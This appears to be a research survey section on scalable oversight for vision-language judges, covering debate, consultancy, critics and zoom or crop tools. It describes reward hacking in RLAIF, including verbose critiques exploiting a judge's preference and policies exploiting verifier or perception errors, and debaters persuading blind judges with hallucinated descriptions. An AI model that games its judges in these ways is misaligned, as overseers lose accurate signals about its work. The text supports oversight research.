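Visual judges can have the same combination. Those that Zou and colleagues tested favoured more informative answers, and a captioning policy can easily add detail. No one has shown that the predictions carry over to images, but Hong and colleagues' 202 pairs are a test of the same kind. ArtifactReward's selection error on those pairs is 0.20, almost the same as that of the verifier that encouraged padding, but this number alone doesn't show whether ArtifactReward is safe for training.

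## Debate and tools as substitutes for the judge's own perception

MJ1 and Perception-Judge train a judge to perceive better. Developers can instead get the missing perception from other models, which describe the evidence and argue about it in front of the judge, or from tools, such as a program that enlarges part of a photograph.

In debate, two models argue for different answers, and a judge reads the arguments and picks one. In consultancy, a single model argues for one answer, and the judge can usually question it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise systems that are more capable than their judges. Their evidence came from experiments in which debaters revealed information that helped a limited judge classify images (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*).

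Suppose a photograph shows two boats and a buoy, and a model says there are three boats. A judge that can't see the photograph has little reason to doubt this. In a debate, the opponent can say that the third shape is a buoy, and the first model then has to describe the shape in more detail. If it invents a mast, it may contradict something it said earlier, which the judge can notice without seeing the photograph. But if both accounts stay consistent, the judge can't tell which is true.

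### Hidden and visible evidence

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues compared debate, consultancy and direct answering on nine tasks. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judge chose between a correct and an incorrect answer.

Three of the tasks depended on an article that only the debaters could read. All but the weakest judge answered more accurately with debate than with neither debate nor the article. Accuracy was higher still when the judge could read the article, so debate made up for only part of the missing evidence. The debaters could quote the article, and a program verified the quotations. No check this simple exists for a visual description such as "the handle lies parallel to the pipe".

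One task used college-level questions with images, which the judge could also see. The judge was Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters and the only one of the four judge models that could take images. Consultancy did significantly worse than the other methods, while the difference between debate and direct answering was not significant (p = 0.11). Because the judge could see as well as the debaters, the result is little evidence of how debate works when the judge has weaker vision.

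Consultancy did badly partly because the experiment required the consultant to argue for the wrong answer half the time. When the consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen itself, judges were about as convinced by its wrong choices as by its right ones. In debate, judges rejected wrong choices much more often than in consultancy, though they also rejected more of the right ones.

### A judge that never sees the image

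Adhikari and Lapata (2025), in *Debating for Better Reasoning*, removed the judge's sight completely. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Four open vision-language models, each with about 7 billion parameters, answer questions about images. The researchers keep the questions on which a pair of models disagree.
2. Each model in the pair writes a description of the image.
3. The two models argue for two rounds. Each defends the answer it actually gave, so neither has to argue for something it doesn't "believe".
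4. The judge, a text-only model with 32 billion parameters, reads the question, both descriptions and the arguments. It rates each side's premises, checks the best ones against that side's own description, and picks an answer.

In the consultancy version, one model argues for its answer and the judge asks it questions for the same number of rounds. The table gives accuracy on the disputed questions in per cent. The first column of figures is the model's own accuracy, the next two are the judge's, and the last is debate's lead over consultancy in percentage points.

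| Model | Alone | Consultancy | Debate | Debate's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo-O | 30.7 | 46.5 | 59.3 | 12.8 |
| Molmo-D | 37.7 | 51.7 | 58.7 | 7.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 45.2 | 55.3 | 58.6 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 55.0 | 59.9 | 60.5 | 0.6 |

Much of the almost 29-point gain in Molmo-O's row comes from the judge choosing Molmo-O's opponents, which were usually better. The first column averages about 42%, which is roughly what a judge would score by picking a debater at random, and implies that one of the two debaters was right in about 84% of disputes. If that holds for the disputes involving Molmo-O, its opponents were right in about 54% of them, and a judge that always chose the opponent would come within six points of the debate score. A judge that always chose Qwen2.5-VL in its disputes would score 55.0%, which is 5.5 points below debate.

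The blind judge therefore adds only about six points beyond what comes from knowing which debater is usually better. Debate's lead over consultancy also shrinks as the model's own accuracy rises, which fits the idea that debate helps mainly by giving the judge access to a better model's answer. The researchers report that both debate and consultancy made results worse where one debater was much stronger than the other, as with Qwen2.5-VL and Molmo-O on yes-or-no questions.

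The judge is also weak only in perception. It is more than four times the size of the debaters and learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. Many of the questions involve mathematics or college subjects, so the judge may be able to work out an answer from a decent description. The main results don't include a test where the same judge gets the two descriptions without the arguments, which would show how much the arguments contribute.

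The instructions create a further problem by telling the judge to rate a premise as acceptable if it makes sense "based on common sense", and as credible if it gives a lot of detail. A debater would lose marks on the first criterion for truthfully reporting a five-legged dog, and gain marks on the second for inventing a detailed background. The same language prior and preference for informative answers mislead judges that can see the image, and a blind judge has even less to correct them with. Adhikari and Lapata acknowledge that an eloquent model with a hallucinated description can lead the judge to a false conclusion.

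The paper calls a model deceptive if it convinces the judge more often than it is right. In consultancy, every model except Qwen2.5-VL was deceptive by this definition, while in debate, win rates roughly matched accuracy. Part of this improvement comes from the format itself, because two debaters can't both win the same debate, but two consultants can each convince the judge every time.

### Errors that both debaters share

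When two models make the same mistake, they don't disagree, so no debate takes place. The published figures allow an estimate of how often this happened on MME, the set of yes-or-no questions. Two models that are both wrong about a yes-or-no question must have given the same answer, so for any pair

errors of A + errors of B = disagreements + 2 × shared errors

The four models were wrong on 24.8% of these questions on average, and the number of debates implies that a typical pair disagreed on about 28.5%. Both models in a typical pair were therefore wrong on (49.6 − 28.5) / 2, or about 10.6%, of all questions. These shared errors make up more than two-fifths of a typical model's mistakes, and none of them reached the judge. If the models had erred independently, both would have been wrong on only about 6% of questions.

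The share could be higher on images like those in CounterCount, which mislead many models in the same way. Choosing debaters from different model families may help, but three of the four models here came from different developers and the overlap was still large.

### Training on a blind judge's verdicts

Adhikari and Lapata also trained vision-language models on the judge's written explanations, using some of the question sets for training and another for testing. The older LLaVA-1.5 improved from an average of 45.3% to 52.1% with explanations from debates, but fell to 43.4% with explanations from consultancy. LLaVA-OneVision, one of the debaters, rose from 63.2% to 67.5% with debate and to 65.0% with consultancy.

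A judge without sight can therefore produce useful training data for models with sight, though it is less clear what those models learned. The explanations came from a larger model that reasons well, so the gains may reflect better reasoning more than better perception. The same judge wrote both sets of explanations, so the drop after consultancy suggests that the quality of the verdicts matters too. The models were also trained on examples in the ordinary way, and the debaters were not rewarded for persuading the judge.

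*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a model wrote solutions to mathematics problems and a weaker, unchanging judge decided whether each was correct. In one version, the same model also played a critic that argued against the solution. The judge voted eight times. The solver earned the share of votes that accepted the solution, and the critic earned the share that rejected it.

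Without a critic, the reward kept rising while the solutions got worse. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and then largely held steady. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The stability is probably the more important result, because a developer without the true answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

Debate worked only with a limit on the length of critiques. In early experiments without one, critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem because the judge favoured wordy arguments. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this.

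These experiments used text. A judge of mathematics can read the whole solution and check the step the critic attacks, but a judge of images may be unable to check the critic's claim. A critic rewarded for convincing the judge that a caption is wrong could learn to report tiny defects that the judge can't make out, and a word limit wouldn't prevent this.

### Checking a claim or taking it on trust

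Elasky and colleagues studied when a critic helps a judge that has all the evidence. Their judges saw a programming problem or logic puzzle and a stronger model's answer, and decided whether the answer was correct. Three of the five model pairings did better with a critic than with consultancy, by 7 to 16 points of macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect answers). The other two showed no clear difference.

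In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, critic and judge were about equally good, and the judge did much less of its own checking once it had a critique. The researchers acknowledge that five pairings are too few to separate these conditions from general differences in ability. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single critique may provide most of the benefit without them.

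When a critic points to a specific place in an image, the judge can check that place instead of searching the whole image. If the judge still can't see the detail, it has to decide whether to trust the critic, just as a judge without the image would.

Some debate systems use instructions to encourage checking against the image. The image version of *iMAD* (2025) requires debaters to justify their claims from the image, and the judge to make sure that its answer fits both the image and the debate. *Seeing Before Agreeing* (2026) tells the judge to read the image itself and use the debate only as "auxiliary evidence". The judge must still choose one of the answers from the debate, so it can't correct an error that all the debaters share. Such instructions also can't enable a judge to see what it is unable to perceive, and a similar warning helped only a little in CounterCount.

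People may benefit from debate more reliably than weaker models do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports text-only experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific topics, in which Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while consultancy made no significant difference. Among the model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which could be due to chance.

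The models started with far more knowledge of the topics, so they had less to gain. The improvement in people is encouraging, but they were still wrong more than 40% of the time. The study balanced people who started with correct and incorrect beliefs about each topic. A judge that expects every dog to have four legs also starts with a false belief, but no result here shows whether debate would correct a visual expectation as effectively as a mistaken belief about science.

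### Judges that can zoom in

Tools let a judge gather evidence itself. *ARM-Thinker* (Ding, Fang and colleagues, 2025) trains a judge that can crop and enlarge an image, retrieve pages from a long document, and run 19 checks on text, such as counting words. In one example, two answers give different zip codes for mailing a complaint form. The untrained model accepts the wrong one. The trained judge retrieves the relevant pages, finds the mailing address and picks the right answer.

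The researchers tested the judge and the Qwen2.5-VL-7B model it started from, each with and without tools. ARMBench-VL measures how well a model judges, and V* measures how well it answers questions about small details. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model | ARMBench-VL | V* |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, no tools | 46.1 | 75.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with tools | 44.3 | 50.3 |
| ARM-Thinker, no tools | 59.2 | 82.2 |
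| ARM-Thinker, with tools | 64.6 | 86.4 |

Tools made the untrained model worse, lowering its score on V* by 25 points. They helped ARM-Thinker, but account for 5.4 points of its 18.5-point gain on ARMBench-VL. The other 13 or so came from training and remained when the model had no tools. ARMBench-VL also includes tasks on following written instructions, where the tools count words or check for required phrases, so the overall figure doesn't show how much of the 5.4 points came from better perception.

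ARM-Thinker's training first rewards any attempt to use a tool. Later it rewards correct verdicts, with a bonus if the judge also used a tool successfully. When the researchers rewarded only accuracy and format, the judge made fewer tool calls and did worst. A fixed bonus for every call led to more calls but only slightly better accuracy, 78.5% compared with 77.5%. Even the final design gives the same bonus whether cropping the image changed the verdict or the judge would have been right without it.

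*VR-Thinker* applies the same idea to judges of generated images and video. Loading every frame at the start uses up the model's input limit, which forces developers to drop frames and lose detail. VR-Thinker's judge can instead request visual evidence as it reasons, and a memory window limits how much it holds. This could ease the trade-off between the number of frames and their sharpness, provided the judge requests the right frames. It may miss a glitch if the frames it has already viewed show no sign of one.

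### Whether the zoomed image affects the answer

Even if a judge zooms in on a detail, the enlarged image may have no effect on its verdict. In *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this in six models that answer questions about images. They replaced every crop a model requested with one of the same shape from elsewhere in the picture.

On V*, DeepEyes's accuracy went from 83.3% to 83.8%, so the content of its crops made almost no difference. It also scored 83.3% without any tools. Thyme's accuracy fell by only one point, but Mini-o3's dropped from 87.8% to 23.6% and Qwen3-VL-8B's from 91.1% to 30.4%.

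The models depended on the crops less than those large drops suggest. Mini-o3 often detected that the crop was wrong and called the tool again, and it reached the limit on tool calls in 85% of cases. When the researchers made models answer at the limit, accuracy recovered somewhat but stayed well below normal. Detecting a wrong crop is a good sign in a judge, but the judge gives no verdict if it keeps requesting crops until it runs out of calls.

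None of these models was judging another model's answer. The same substitution would work on a judge and would complement Khanbayov and Kurban's edited images. If a judge's verdict stays the same whatever its crops show, its zooming is no evidence that it checked anything.

Other tests of tools have found modest benefits. In *AgentVista* (2026), a set of very difficult visual tasks, image tools alone raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 18.2% to 20.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 13.4% to 17.2%. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) examined two trained agents on four kinds of task and found little evidence that tools consistently let them solve more problems. The agents often used tools on questions they could already answer. The paper recommends rewarding tool use for the information it adds, which ARM-Thinker's bonus doesn't measure.

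### When a tool's errors become the judge's

A crop contains real pixels from the image, so it can't add a boat that isn't there, though it can show the wrong place or leave out context the judge needs. Object detectors and speech recognizers instead return a claim about the evidence, such as "three boats" or a line of transcribed speech. If the judge can't check that claim, it adopts the tool's errors.

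A judge that relied on GenEval's detector, for example, could miss the same backpack the detector missed, however well it reasoned afterwards. Even a perfect transcript of speech leaves out the speaker's tone of voice.

Letting the judge overrule its tool doesn't necessarily help. Suppose a detector counts correctly in 90 of 100 images. A judge that always accepts the detector's count is right 90 times. If the judge corrects 4 of the 10 wrong counts but changes 9 of the 90 correct ones to wrong ones, it is right only 85 times. Overruling helps only if the judge corrects more errors than it introduces, and a judge that needs a detector because it counts badly may not do so.

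Tools work best when they take over a step that the judge does badly and produce a result that something else can check. In GenOlympiad's method, for example, the judge marks the objects and a program counts them. The marks are visible in the picture, so a missed object is easier to notice than from a total alone.

A verifier can also choose the wrong tool. *Multimodal Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Verifier for AI Agents* (2025) describes a verifier that selects checks for each training example. It uses a visual grounding check in almost all cases and can add others, such as an exact match for counts or a tolerance for measurements. This avoids applying one rule to every question. But if the verifier allows a tolerance where an exact count is needed, "seven birds" could earn credit for a picture of eight. A policy could learn to exploit that error just as it exploits a judge's perceptual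 errors.

### Evidence that a debater can point to

Debate and tools can compensate for each other's weaknesses. Cropping an image helps only if the judge knows where to look. A debater can point to the place but may lie about what is there, which the judge can check by looking at the crop. Together they could let a judge check claims it would never have found on its own, which is the closest visual equivalent in scalable oversight to a critic pointing at one line of a proof.

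Pointing to part of an image works best for claims about something in a particular place, such as a sixth finger or a misspelled sign. To show that a picture contains no boats, a debater would have to go through all of it, but an opponent could refute the claim by pointing to one boat. Sound and video need other ways of pointing. A debater could give the time at which a cup jumps across a table, and the judge could then request every frame around that moment. For a tone of voice, a debater could play two recordings side by side. In Miller and colleagues' experiments, this made the task much easier for the Gemini models.

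Pointing a judge to the evidence doesn't help if the judge can't interpret it. Li and colleagues' video reward model couldn't reliably detect mild loss of motion until they gave it the differences between frames as a separate input. Radiologists would likewise have nothing to check in a debate between two models about which part of an X-ray reveals a patient's race.
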